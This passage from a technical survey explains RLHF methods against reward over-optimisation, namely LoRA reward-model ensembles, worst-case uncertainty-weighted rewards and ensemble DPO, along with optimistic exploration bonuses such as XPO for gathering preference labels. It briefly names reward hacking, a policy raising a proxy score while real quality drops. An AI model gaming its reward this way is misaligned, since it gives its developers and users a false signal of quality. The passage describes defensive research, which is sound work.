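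Training several full reward models takes a lot of compute, so some developers build ensembles whose members share most of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises work in which members with separate LoRA modules (small trainable additions to the shared network) made an ensemble more resistant to reward hacking than members that differed only in the final layer.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* replaces the single score with a distribution over scores and derives an effective reward from it, either by Bayesian inference or by planning for the worst-case distribution, with deviations measured by KL divergence. If the score is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and the penalty is τ per unit of KL divergence, the worst-case effective reward is μ − σ²/(2τ), which is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with coefficient 1/(2τ). The best-case effective reward under the same penalty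 is μ + σ²/(2τ).

Pessimism can also work without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with β log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several such policies, puts their implicit rewards on a common scale and takes the lowest for each response. Apart from the scaling, the resulting policy gives each response the lowest probability that any of the trained policies gives it, and then normalises.

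### Best-case bonuses for collecting preferences

Worst-case scoring suits a fixed set of comparisons. If people or a stronger model can still label new responses, the developer also has to choose which responses to show them. Sampling from the current policy may never produce a good response that has a very low probability under that policy. If the best response has a probability of one in 100,000, drawing two samples in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 2% chance of producing it.

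*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) adds a bonus for responses in regions the model has rarely visited, as UCB does for rarely tried actions. In each round, a scoring model ranks the new response with the existing pair and keeps the best and worst. The policy then trains on this pair with the bonus and becomes the reference for the next round.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that online DPO, which samples without an exploration bonus, can fail. The example has one step and two actions, and π_ref rarely takes the better one. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

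Their algorithm, XPO, shows labellers one response from the current policy and one from π_ref. It adds a single term to the DPO loss:

α × the sum of log π over the responses that came from π_ref

Minimising this term lowers the probability of responses the reference already produces. The link to the optimistic rule is that the best policy satisfies

β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V

where V is the highest value that any policy can reach after the KL penalty. For a given reward, a lower probability on the reference's responses therefore means a higher V. The bonus pushes training towards the most favourable value that still fits the comparisons, and new labels then test it.

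Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a near-optimal policy even when π_ref covers good responses poorly, under conditions on how hard the problem is to explore. In their preliminary experiment, XPO matched DPO variants that do not explore systematically, with significantly less preference data.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) disputes the theory behind the bonuses in XPO and two similar methods, arguing that they cannot produce real optimism and cover only the KL penalty. If so, the savings in labels may come from more varied responses rather than from the optimistic rule. Counting labels alone cannot separate these explanations, so an experimenter would also have to check whether the estimated values exceed the true ones for rarely sampled responses.

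Tests of pessimistic, worst-case scoring hold the reward models fixed and measure how far a policy can raise the score before quality drops, while tests of optimistic exploration bonuses measure how many new labels a policy needs. A developer could use both methods by collecting comparisons with an exploration bonus and then training the final policy on the lowest score in an ensemble, but success at each stage separately would not prove that the combination works.

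A gold reward model can be used to measure over-optimisation because it can score thousands of responses cheaply. However, it may share flaws with the reward models under test, particularly if they had similar pretraining. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends checking the final system with new human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests. The experiments described here measure benchmark performance, so they do not show how often either rule helps or harms people who use a deployed assistant.
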